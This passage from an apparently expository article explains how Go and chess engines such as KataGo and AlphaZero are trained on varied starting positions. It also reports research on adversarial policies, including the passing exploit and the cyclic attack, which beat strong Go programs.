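- two or three leading moves received 85 per cent of the visits.

A restarted game then takes an alternative that the original game did not play. These rules make sense for efficient learning because they avoid decided games and focus training on choices that were difficult for the search.

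Braun's rules also exclude positions in which the program is confident and wrong. By move 24, the victim described earlier was 98 per cent sure it would win, which is equivalent to a value estimate of 0.96 if there are no draws. That estimate would keep the position out of the archive.

Among the positions that do qualify, the program makes 30 per cent of its choices at random. For the rest, it prefers positions where the search changed the network's first estimate, with a weight of

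$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert v_{\text{search}} - v_{\text{network}}\rvert}$$

A position gets a weight of 0.5 if the search lowers the network's estimate from 0.6 to 0.1, but only 0.07 if the search lowers it to 0.59. When the search gives the same wrong estimate as the network, the weight is zero, and only the random 30 per cent can select the position.

The finished program reached a rating of 3,251 at 100,000 searches per move, on a scale based on matches against Stockfish 13, an older version of a leading chess engine. Braun attributes this rating to the whole system. He did not train a version without the restarts, so the rating shows only that they are compatible with strong play. He also did not train an adversary against the program.

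### Starting positions that the program did not choose

The random openings in Braun's system avoid the limits of an archive. They last between zero and eight moves, counting both players, and neither the policy prior nor the value estimate influences them. A player might give away a queen on the third move, and the program has to play on from there. But each side makes at most four random moves. About one game in 18 has no random moves and starts from the normal initial position.

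Forced openings serve a similar purpose in Hex. Daliri (2022) argues in a University of Alberta thesis, *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, that AlphaZero may not learn how to answer a bad opening because it trains mostly against its own preferred moves. He therefore forced one or more opening moves in training games on 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 boards.

To test the programs, Daliri used MoHex, which can prove which moves win in positions on boards this small. The programs that trained with forced openings learned to find the winning moves faster. Checking moves against proven answers is a stricter test than self-play results, because it can expose mistakes that both players share. However, he took the test positions from actual games and did not search specifically for positions that an opponent would construct.

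Small boards also make forced openings much easier. A 6 by 6 board has 36 possible first moves and 1,260 sequences of two moves. A full Go board has 129,960 sequences of two moves and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ of six. Training could cover the answers to every bad first move in Go, but not to every long plan that begins with several bad moves.

Chess puzzles are a more direct test, because people composed or collected them to confuse computers. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero with half of its games starting from the normal position and half from a puzzle, without giving it the solutions. The Challenge set contains puzzles that need a series of correct moves. The Penrose set tests whether the program can tell a win from a draw or a loss. It includes variations on two positions by the physicist Roger Penrose, and fortresses, in which the weaker side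 can hold out because the stronger side cannot break through.

| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half the games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also starting from later positions in the Challenge solutions | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| Also sampling the first 15 moves of each game | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also varying the counter for the 50-move draw rule | 94.11% | 100% |

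In these tests, ordinary self-play left errors that even a million search passes per position did not correct. In the original Penrose position, the right moves lead to a draw. The network alone evaluated them as winning for White, and the estimate after the search was a loss for White. When training included puzzle starts, both estimates were correct.

The large improvement shows that the network could represent the right answers and that self-play could find them, but training had lacked games from those positions. The further gains in the Challenge set suggest that a starting position alone is sometimes not enough. If the solution needs many precise moves, the players may never complete it, and the network then learns the wrong value from the result. Starting from later positions in the solution shortens the part they have to discover.

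Those scores are for puzzles the program had trained on. Zahavy and colleagues also split the Penrose set into 36 training positions and 17 test positions in two ways. The first split was random, and most test positions had close variations among the training positions. The program solved 15 of the 17 test positions (88.24 per cent). For the second split, they removed the original Penrose position and all its variations from training, and the program solved 2 of the 17 removed positions (11.76 per cent).

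The percentages are rough because there were so few positions and the second test used only one family of puzzles, but the difference is still large. Training on a pattern prepared the program for small changes to that pattern but hardly helped with another pattern that people would recognize as the same kind of puzzle.

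## Case reports of training on positions from outside self-play

Zahavy and colleagues used chess puzzles with known answers. In late 2019, KataGo's developer tried the same approach on an unsolved Go problem and described the result on the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm that supported KataGo's early training. The problem is number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection that the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713.

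### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

Many Go players consider this problem the hardest ever composed. Black moves first, and the task is to find the best score for both sides. Huge groups race to capture each other with no liberty to spare, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. People have published whole books on the problem without settling it.

As far as KataGo's developer knew, every earlier program missed many of the key moves, including KataGo's June 2019 network. He thought they failed because the strange shapes and precise fights made the networks' general knowledge useless. Strong programs were already known to handle both poorly in ordinary games.

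KataGo trained on the problem for one week on 28 GPUs, starting from the strongest network of the June run. That run had taken 19 days to learn the whole game on similar hardware, so this one problem took more than a third as long. About 70 per cent of the new games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to maintain the network's general skill. The developer had begun with an even split but raised the problem's share, partly because games from the problem start on a half-filled board and so produce fewer positions each.

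About one in six of the games from the problem started at its first position. The rest started at random positions within variations that people had analysed or that KataGo had preferred in the first few days. The network received no human evaluations or recommended moves.

Choosing evenly among all the positions in these variations would have wasted most of the games. If the number of stored positions doubles with every move, from 1 at the start to 1,024 after ten moves, about half of all the positions are at the last move, where little is left to decide. The developer therefore made the chance of picking a position fall exponentially with its move number, so that about the same number of games started from each stage of the problem.

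He also set the komi in each starting position to KataGo's estimate of the fair value at the time, with a little random variation. With the usual komi of 7.5, Black would lose the game whether ahead by 3 points on the board or behind by 2, but with a komi near 3, the two results would differ. This probably also helped to correct wrong estimates, because if the network overrates Black's position by five points, the komi is five points too high and White should win most of the games.

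### What the network learned about the problem

During the week, KataGo kept rediscovering known human variations and switching between them. It didn't find the guzumi move, one of the strangest in the accepted solution, until the last few days. By the end it could distinguish fights that differed by a single liberty and had found apparent mistakes in some of the human side variations. It also proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo's line had White winning by 1 or 2.

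The three new moves are better evidence of independent discovery than the guzumi move. People already believed that the guzumi move was part of the main line, so some of the starting positions probably came after it. The network could learn from games starting there that the move worked before the search ever chose it. The new moves were missing from the human solutions, so the network had no such help with them, although starting games from nearby positions made them much easier to find.

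Some errors remained after one week of training. In a few lines, the network's estimate was far from the one KataGo reached after playing the line out, and in others the search needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. Early human study seemed to support the new moves, but nobody could prove them correct. A volunteer known as Friday9i later trained a larger network on the problem for nearly a year. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, this kind of specialized network, together with long human analysis, led to significant further discoveries after 2019.

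The developer called the run informal and asked how reliably it would replicate. The run had no control network that spent the same week training on ordinary games. This does little to weaken the claim that the starting positions mattered, because such a network would almost certainly have stayed poor at the problem, which ordinary self-play would essentially never reach.

It matters more for identifying which change produced the result. The run also used a shorter window of recent data and the adjusted komi, and it trained more often on positions where the search result differed strongly from the policy prior. Most importantly, the developer did not try starting every problem game from the first position. He feared that the program might not learn the problem at all that way, and he left open whether it would have explored enough to avoid getting stuck.

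### Hint positions

In 2020, the developer moved from a single problem to a broader set of positions. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the data for the networks released as KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* came from human games and other outside sources. Some of these positions were simply the start of a self-play game. Others were hint positions, which come with a suggested move that might be good and that the network might not expect.

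The hint guarantees that the suggested move receives noise and a deeper search. An invented example shows why both are needed. In a search of 800 passes, four ordinary moves look even, with a value of 0, and share nearly all of the policy prior. A fifth move is much better, but its prior is 0.0001. The first three visits to it each return −0.2, and only the fourth reaches the follow-up that makes it work. From then on, every visit returns 0.4.

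1. The game begins from the stored position, so the first search has that position as its root.
2. KataGo adds noise to the suggested move. Suppose this raises its prior to 0.022, as for a typical noisy move in the AlphaZero example.
3. The search tries the move and gets −0.2. PUCT alone would give up after two or three visits, before finding the follow-up.
4. The hint makes the search continue. If the extra depth comes from KataGo's forced playouts, the fourth visit comes after about 205 passes and the fifth after about 364.
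5. The move's average is now (3 × −0.2 + 2 × 0.4) / 5, or 0.04. That is better than the alternatives, so PUCT gives it most of the remaining passes without any forcing.
6. The move finishes with more than half of the visits. Training raises its prior sharply, and the program will probably play it, which adds a game result to the data.

Random noise can start the same process, but only by chance. In the earlier example, the noise favoured a dozen points in each draw, and a particular point was among them about 3 per cent of the time. KataGo uses noise on only a quarter of its turns. If ordinary self-play reached the position once in 100,000 games, noise would favour the right move there about once in 12 million games. If 1,000 hint positions instead share 5 per cent of all games equally, each one starts a game once in 20,000 games, and its suggested move gets the extra visits every time.

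Hinted moves have an advantage over noise because they carry information: a person or another program chose them for a reason, while noise is spread without regard to which moves are promising. A wrong hint also does little harm if pruning removes its forced visits from the policy target, as it does for other bad moves.

Even with a hint, the search still relies on the value estimate to decide whether to keep exploring a move. If the follow-up in the example had needed twenty visits to find, the search would have dropped the move and the game would have continued with one of the four ordinary ones. Starting the game after the move avoids this problem, because the players then have to play from the resulting position. A hint also covers only one move, so if a plan needs three strange moves in a row, the search has to find the second and third without help, or someone has to store those positions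 as well.

### The flying dagger joseki

One target of the 2020 training was the flying dagger, a joseki named after the professional player Mi Yuting. It begins with an invasion at the 3-3 point and quickly turns into a fight with a great many branches. KataGo's developer, who posts on Go forums as lightvector, thought it might be more complex than the most notorious older josekis. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, a post about the joseki's tactics, lightvector (2021) wrote that some lines can be "very difficult or outright blind spots" for programs trained without help.

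KataGo's developer knew about the gap before he changed the training. In March 2020, a KataGo release added a setting, named after Mi Yuting's dagger, that makes the program avoid an opening its networks "may play poorly". According to the release notes, using the setting tends to make the openings much more varied against programs such as Leela Zero, another open-source Go program. This suggests that the two programs kept choosing this joseki when they played each other. KataGo's weakness was therefore in an opening that came up often against a normal opponent, in lines that were hard to read and that the network had not learned to handle through self-play.

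The setting avoided the problem in matches but taught the network nothing about the joseki. The experimental networks trained on positions from outside self-play, and the developer hoped they would understand the joseki significantly better, though not perfectly. He published no test of whether they did. In the forum thread *KataGo v1.4*, a user who doubted an evaluation from one of these networks wondered whether the network had overfitted, since the position came from a flying dagger variation. This is only one user's suspicion, but it is reasonable to check for overfitting when a network has had special training on one joseki.

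### The effect on ordinary strength

KataGo's developer warned that the new networks might be slightly weaker than the old ones in pure self-play. He suggested they had to "spend effort" on shapes that rarely came up in self-play. He hoped they would do better against other opponents and in new kinds of positions, but said this still needed testing.

The run's ratings allow a rough comparison of training with and without outside data. The first 117 days used no outside data, and the experiments with it followed. KataGo's *New Neural Nets, Optional Wider Analysis, Bugfixes* released the last networks from those 117 days. KataGo's project history gives Elo ratings for three network sizes, based on games between KataGo versions with 1,200 visits per move. A block is a group of layers, so more blocks make a deeper network.

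| Network | Gain in the 21 to 25 days before day 117 | Rating at day 117 | Rating at day 145.5 | Gain with outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | 16 | 1529 | 1539 | 10 |
| 30 blocks | 24 | 1643 | 1648 | 5 |
| 40 blocks | 74 | 1687 | 1690 | 3 |

Progress nearly stopped once training included the outside data, although no network got clearly worse. The developer estimated an uncertainty of about 15 points for similar comparisons, so gains of 3 to 10 points could be chance. He called the results of these experiments mixed.

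The table cannot show that outside positions caused the slowdown. The networks may have reached the limit of what they could learn at their current learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. When the developer lowered that rate in the last days of the run, the 30-block network gained 260 points and the 40-block network gained 229. Outside data remained part of the training, but he attributed these gains to the lower learning rate.

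A fair test would have continued training two copies of the network from day 117, one with outside positions and one without. It would also have needed a second measure besides games between KataGo versions, because those games show any loss of strength from learning other shapes but very little of the benefit.

### A network for 9 by 9 boards

The next case began as an attempt to build an opening book, a large tree of analysed openings, for 9 by 9 Go. KataGo ran for a few months in early 2023 to generate it. According to KataGo's opening book site, the developer then gave up because the program's evaluations of many important variations were too poor, even though it was among the strongest on that board size.

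He decided to improve the network instead. For about three months, three personal GPUs continued training the main network on 9 by 9 games from a wide range of starting positions. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists where they came from:

- the tree of positions from the failed opening book
- blind spots that people had identified by hand
- games between top programs, and human professional and amateur games
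- games that KataGo had won or lost, but not drawn, against other versions of itself
- games between two KataGo versions in which one had far more computation
- openings and handicap patterns that people had specified by hand

The failed book was useful here because it covered a wide range of openings, even though it evaluated them badly. Training took only positions from the book, and the results came from the new games. The games in which one side had more computation could also expose errors that both players share in normal self-play, since the side with the longer search is more likely to find the refutation.

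In some fast tests with varied forced openings, the new network rated up to 200 Elo above KataGo's main networks on this board, an expected score of about 76 per cent. The forced openings make this a broader test than games from the empty board, but the developer cautioned that the figure depends heavily on the choice of openings and the length of the search.

Some of the gain may also have come from specializing in 9 by 9 rather than from the unusual starting positions. Few of the games in KataGo's 2019 run were on a board this small, so three months of ordinary 9 by 9 self-play might have produced a good part of the improvement. The developer didn't train a network that way for comparison, so the 200-point gain includes both effects.

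Specialization made the network worse on the full board, where its evaluations drifted away from fair and it seemed to have forgotten some important josekis. The developer expected that even on the small board it would have "randomly different blind spots" and misjudge a few variations that the main networks handled better.

### An opening that changed its evaluation twice

The 3-4 point is an opening move near a corner. On a 9 by 9 board, the main networks initially rated it poorly for Black, but deeper analysis made it look playable. KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* reports that the first attempt at an opening book found no refutation even with hundreds of millions of visits. Black survived only through a line in which nearly every move was forced. In some variations Black won after more than 70 moves by one or two ko threats, which are moves a player makes elsewhere that the opponent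 has to answer, so that the player can then retake a ko.

The fine-tuned network misjudged fewer positions in these fights, and its evaluations supported the view that Black could draw or win them. However, it also suggested a different, simpler move for White earlier in the line, after which the analysis gives White a small win. Better training thus revealed the strength of a move that the older networks had not established in a very large search, which had examined the complicated fights at length. Even so, the developer remained far from sure that the opening loses.

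Some lines remained difficult after training. Another defence for Black leads to a fight in which older networks were badly wrong about whether an invading white group would live. Even the new network is not particularly confident about the critical variations until they are on the board, about 30 moves deep.

### Opening books and the 2026 update

The developer used the fine-tuned network to build the 9 by 9 opening books he published in October 2023. The method addresses the same problem as a hint, but nobody has to name the neglected move. KataGo picks a position in the book and searches it with every move already in the book banned. It adds the move it finds, then bans that move too and searches again to evaluate what is left. The banned moves get no visits, so the next candidates receive thousands each, however low their priors were.

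For the 9 by 9 books, KataGo used up to 500,000 visits at a time. The developer also directed the search by hand towards some lines that needed it. The site describes banning favoured moves as extremely effective at exposing blind spots, provided the blind spots lie within the part of the game that the book covers.

In February 2026 the developer expanded the 9 by 9 books by about 70 per cent. The larger books resolved various blind spots and missed lines. The evaluations of some variations several moves into the game changed from a draw to a win or loss, or the reverse, and *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) gives examples of both. Many of the moves whose evaluations changed had looked close to a draw in the old books, but slightly worse than the preferred move. One move that had looked like a probable mistake became a possible draw, though its estimated score was still suspicious.

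All the evaluations that flipped from winning to losing were in relatively deep positions. Most of the openings that the old books considered drawn stayed drawn, and the developer knew of no major opening line that had been refuted. This fits the pattern of the earlier calculations, in which errors are more likely away from the main lines. But the main lines in the books are also searched more thoroughly, so an error there has had more chances to be found. The books also contain no proofs, so a changed evaluation shows only that a longer analysis gave a different result from a shorter one.

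### How people found the gaps

In each case, somebody already had a good idea of where the network was weak. Players had studied the Igo Hatsuyoron problem for three centuries, and Thomas Redecker, who worked with the developer on the 2019 run, had already publicized how programs failed at it. The flying dagger was a famous joseki. On the small board, months of work on the failed book had produced a large collection of positions that the main networks misjudged.

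*KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021) describes a position from a match against Leela Zero in which KataGo misread a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that ends in capture unless another stone gets in the way. sunshower found the position around June and waited to see whether further training would correct the mistake. In December, the highest-rated 40-block network still recommended a losing move after more than 500,000 visits. The final network of the 2020 run had handled the same ladder correctly, so the weakness was either new or recurring.

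The developer replied that the network was misreading a deep tactic, which he considered not exactly a blind spot, and said he would see whether the position could be a useful training sample. Six months of self-play run by volunteers had not fixed the error. Training on the position might well have fixed it, but a user first had to play that match, notice the error and report it.

KataGo's main run has since made such repairs routinely. Its network notes mention continuing fixes for blind spots and particular misjudgements through 2025. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that a small share of self-play games has started from positions based on the cyclic attack since December 2022. The developer asked in 2019 whether there is a more general remedy than training on each known weakness, and that question applies to all of these repairs.

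## Attacks on finished programs

KataGo could train on those weaknesses only after someone had noticed them, but an adversary can find weaknesses that nobody has noticed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two adversaries that Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained against a strong 2022 KataGo network. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many players used it for practice and analysis, but as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses the adversaries found.

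### How the adversary trains

The adversary learns much as KataGo does, except that it plays every game against the victim, a copy of KataGo that does not learn. The training data includes only positions where the adversary is to move, because the adversary is trained to beat the victim, not to imitate it.

In self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead samples the victim's replies from the victim's policy prior. An attacker therefore has to be able to run the victim's network on any position, but doesn't need to see its parameters. During the game, the adversary can only place stones and pass, like any other player.

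The adversary starts with random parameters and would lose every game to a strong opponent, so in the longer of their two runs, Wang and colleagues first trained it against early KataGo networks that played from the policy prior without search. They switched to a stronger network whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network, they raised that network's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

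Weak victims probably also help the adversary learn long plans, because they may lose to a clumsy version of a plan, which the adversary can then improve. This is an inference, but the games are consistent with it. Partway through training, the adversary won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, whatever their shape, and a moderate search could defeat this attack. Later it targeted groups that form a ring, and towards the end it learned to set traps deep enough to beat a long search.

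The adversary found its attacks even though the team had switched off several settings that vary KataGo's own games, including handicaps, forked games and random komi. Every win against the fixed victim made similar games more likely, so the adversary's exploration, unlike random variation, was directed toward winning games.

| Program | Training games | Computation in GPU-days | Share of the victim's computation |
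|---|---|---|---|
| First adversary (passing exploit) | 92,000 | 20 | 0.13% |
| Second adversary (cyclic attack) | 1.0 million | 2,223 | 14% |
| KataGo victim | 57 million | at least 15,881 | 100% |

The second adversary trained on less than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo. It used a larger share of KataGo's computation because the victim searched so long in the later games. An earlier version, trained with about half the final computation, already won 94 per cent of its games against a victim with 4,096 visits per move.

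### The passing exploit

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Under the rules of these matches, a computer scored the board and removed stones only from areas that an algorithm could prove safe. Elsewhere, an empty area that touched stones of both colours scored for neither player.

The first adversary takes one corner and scatters stones through the rest of the board, which the victim controls. Any experienced player would call those stones dead. But if the victim passes before capturing them, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The corner then counts for the adversary, while much of the victim's area counts for neither player. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way against the victim without search.

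In a sample of 250 games, the victim passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent in every game and predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's far smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the victim failed because these positions were so unlike those in its self-play games.

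An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. This no longer happened after a new rule stopped the network from passing too early. KataGo's self-play includes occasional random moves, but no games in which one side plays only random moves.

The exploit was easy to stop. It failed when the victim used at least 32 visits per move. It also failed when the victim was not allowed to pass while a pass could still affect the result. With that rule, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games.

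Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that KataGo would have won under the usual way of counting. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under the rules used in the attack and that they had configured it to use them. Their answer is fair, since the network receives the rules as an input. But the failure disappears when KataGo searches with 32 visits, so it matters little in practice.

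### The cyclic attack

With the new passing rule in place, the team trained a second adversary, which found the cyclic attack. It has four steps.

1. The adversary places a small group where the victim is likely to surround it.
2. The victim's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures the whole group, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

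The adversary made 600 visits per move in these matches.

| Victim's search | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits, without the rule | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network, given more than 128 visits, plays better than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary easily. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked as a novice.

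More search helps the victim, but not enough to make it safe. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions, each the victim's last chance to save a game it went on to lose. The victim had played the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. These positions came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against short searches. The final version set deeper traps, in which the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the victim's last chance, up from 6.4. In five positions from games against a victim with a million visits, the victim still chose a losing move when given a billion.

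This makes it harder for KataGo's side positions to correct the error. At the time, their value labels came from searches of 1,500 visits, so the label for a ring in this kind of danger would probably have been wrong too.

### One cyclic game

In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, the victim plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, plays poorly from the start, and before move 10 the victim's estimated chance of winning is above 90 per cent. A strong human would also expect to win from Black's position.

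At move 20, White begins a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. Its other moves stay mostly near the edges, so the victim gains influence over the centre. The team suspects that this makes the victim more willing to ignore White's later moves there.

White starts to use the apparently dead stones at move 74. Over more than 100 moves, it leads Black to form a ring in the top left and gradually surrounds that ring. Until White's move 189, Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who had played Go for a few months might find. Black plays elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing can save the group. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover.

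The analysis gives no further estimates for this game, but the team tracked the victim's estimated chance of winning in many others. It typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture. In a few games it swings back and forth before collapsing. The adversary's estimate is less confident and changes much more slowly.

If a self-play game took this course, KataGo's rule for games that look decided would keep fewer training samples from the positions where the estimate was wrong. This is an inference from the 2019 rule, and nobody has tested whether it contributed to the weakness. It can't be the main cause, because the rule still keeps some of these positions and labels them with the true result. Self-play hardly ever produces such a game, which is a far bigger obstacle.

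### People using the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack himself without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, which would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone. Other players later beat several other Go programs with the same attack.

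These wins show that people could learn the adversary's general plan and adapt it to the victim's replies, so the attack does not depend on one fragile sequence of moves. Because a very large family of games leads to the same error, an estimate of how often self-play would produce any one of them understates the problem.

### Programs with less variety in training

Leela Zero and Facebook's open-source program ELF OpenGo both use AlphaZero's root noise and move temperature, but not KataGo's side positions and forked games. Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against both programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent).

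Since then, Pelrine has also beaten Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. David Wu, KataGo's creator, reported in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged the positions with rings that he tested them on. So the weakness was common among programs of this kind, and KataGo's extra variety did not remove it.

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played the other programs. Its lower win rates against them are therefore weak evidence that the simpler programs were safer, or that KataGo's devices did harm. Another program could disrupt the adversary's plan just by preferring different moves, even if it judged rings no better than KataGo. Wu thinks that most of the difference comes from the adversary's direct training against KataGo. The programs also differed in their networks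 and search lengths, and the two rates are based on only 13 wins.

A better comparison would train a new adversary against each program. Wang and colleagues cite one such attack, by Timbers and colleagues, on a faithful copy of AlphaZero. The adversary won 90 per cent of games when the program played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits. This shows that AlphaZero's own noise and temperature leave exploitable errors, but it can't be used to rank the devices, because the attack used a different method and the victim's strength is uncertain.

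### Wu's explanation

The attacked program used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, suggests that such networks evaluate a group roughly by tracing it in every direction and counting liberties and eyes until the group ends.

The discussion of *Go has been un-solved* describes how a network's layers could count a group's liberties. Each stone's point receives a count from one neighbour, adds any liberty of its own and passes the total to the next. If the count from the east is three and the point has one liberty to the north, it sends four to the west. This works for a group with branches, because the count stops at the end of each branch.

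A ring has no end, so the network can count the same liberties repeatedly. If a ring has five liberties, the count reaches 5 after one circuit, 10 after two and 15 after three. A surrounded group with five liberties may well be lost, but one with 15 would usually be safe. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole ring and nearly every game contains a ring of this kind.

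Wu estimates that the simple method works on over 99.9 per cent of the data in natural games. Even when it miscounts a ring, the group often survives anyway, so the network's prediction is still right. A correct method would have to track which liberties the network has already counted. That is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity, so training exerts little pressure to learn it.

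This could happen even if rings appeared in training. Wu guesses that large rings whose stones are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. At a tenth of that rate, they would still have appeared in about 5,700 of the victim's 57 million training games. He bases his guess on professional games, where a notable case comes up only every few years, so the number in self-play could be very different. Even with thousands of rings in training, the simple count could still work well enough if few of those rings were short of liberties and came under attack.

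The best evidence for his account comes from edited positions. Wu found that the misjudgement usually disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the group inside stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues swapped the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. This broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions completely differently. In the victim's network, the clearest differences were in a few signals at the 26th layer.

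These tests show that the ring itself causes the error. They don't show that the network counts liberties the way Wu describes, and nobody has traced such a procedure inside it. *Go has been un-solved* doubts that Wu's explanation is complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replies that those problems contain no large ring, so they support his view. He is more than 70 per cent confident that the network's design and the lack of data together are the main reason for the error.

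### Whether self-play is to blame

Others blame the training method. A member of Wang's team said in the same discussion that some researchers consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play fails to produce unbeatable strategies. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical self-play has no such guarantee. It can keep cycling through the same strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy loses to another.

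The two explanations can both be true. One commenter imagined a network that has no general way to recognize rings. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it learns to guard against them there, and an opponent then beats it with a ring in the top right. Further training moves the weakness around the board without removing it, because the network never learns the general rule.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested the role of the network's design. They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which every layer can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. Their program learned only from games against itself, using a method similar to KataGo's, and took 563 GPU-days to train. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move it reached the level of the best human players. It also won two of three games against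 professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer made 512 visits per move. A version trained further against the transformer won 78 per cent, even though the transformer made 65,536 visits per move. Pelrine could also carry out this attack by hand.

This is strong evidence that the weakness does not come only from convolutional networks and their counting from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays equal opponents that choose moves the same way it does may have little incentive to explore. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

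Their experiment doesn't rule out the other half of Wu's explanation. The transformer's self-play games presumably contained few endangered rings too, so training did as little to teach it the exception. They also cite a network with both convolutional and transformer layers, which another team trained on games by people and other programs rather than on its own self-play. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. Since rings are rare in those games as well, its vulnerability suggests that the lack of examples matters even when a network doesn't generate its own data.

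A stronger test would keep self-play but make rings common. One user in the lightvector thread suggested training KataGo on toroidal Go, where opposite edges of the board join and rings occur more often. If the network then evaluated rings correctly on an ordinary board, that would suggest the lack of training data on rings is a bigger problem than self-play itself.

### Errors close to ordinary positions

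The cyclic attack takes the victim far from typical play. Lan and colleagues looked for errors much closer to it by taking positions from recorded games, including AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, and adding one or two stones that should make no difference.

A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than a small threshold. A strong program made this check using 800 visits per move. To reduce the risk that the checker would make the same mistake as the program under attack, the team also forced it to consider the best move from the original position. The added stones had to lie inside one player's territory, where people could easily see that they were useless. An attack succeeded if the target program chose a good move in the original position but a clearly losing one after the change.

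In one example, Black can capture a large white group. After the team adds two useless stones far from the fight, KataGo with 50 visits saves four of its own stones instead. The capturing move now has such a low prior that the search does not reveal how good it is.

With two added stones, the team found such errors in over 90 per cent of cases for networks without search. For KataGo with 50 visits, they found one in 58 per cent of the AlphaGo Zero games. Amateur players who checked examples agreed in 90 per cent of them that the program's move was obviously worse.

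So training does leave errors very close to typical play, even though KataGo regularly trains on answering strange moves. But the percentages count games in which a deliberate search found at least one error, not how often a random extra stone causes one. Suppose that a game offers 100,000 possible changes to test and only one change in 100,000 fools the program. If the chances are independent, about 63 per cent of games would still contain an error:

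$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

Random variation in training tests a few changes to each position, while the attack can test thousands and keep the one that is worst for the program. The attack can therefore have a high success rate even when training covers positions near typical play well on average.

Wang and colleagues criticize the setup because the attacker adds a stone for the victim as well as for itself. The move history then implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move, which it might never do. An attacker who could choose the victim's moves would also have easier ways to win. The criticism applies less to the version with a single added stone, and the network still misjudged a position two stones from an ordinary one.

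The length of the search matters more for practical play. Fifty visits is a very short search for KataGo, and Lan and colleagues found that longer searches generally made their attack harder. So search seems to correct errors in positions close to typical play more easily than the cyclic error, which often persisted at ten million visits.

### Noise, branching and exploitability

None of these attacks isolates the effect of noise or forked games. Wang's team compared several KataGo networks from different stages of training, but did not retrain any of them with more noise or more forked games. Tseng's team changed the network's design. Trudeau and Bowling, and later Tsai and colleagues, varied the starting positions in training but did not train adversaries.

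A direct test would train several otherwise identical programs with different amounts of noise and forking rates, then train a new adversary against each with the same amount of computation. The test would need boards of at least 12 by 12, because Wang and colleagues found that their cyclic adversary built rings and won only on boards that large. A test on the 9 by 9 boards common in this research could miss the weakness. The adversaries would also have to train for long enough, or a program could look robust only because its adversary had stopped too early. The attack on KataGo took many GPU-days to become effective against search.

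## Tests of adding attack positions to self-play

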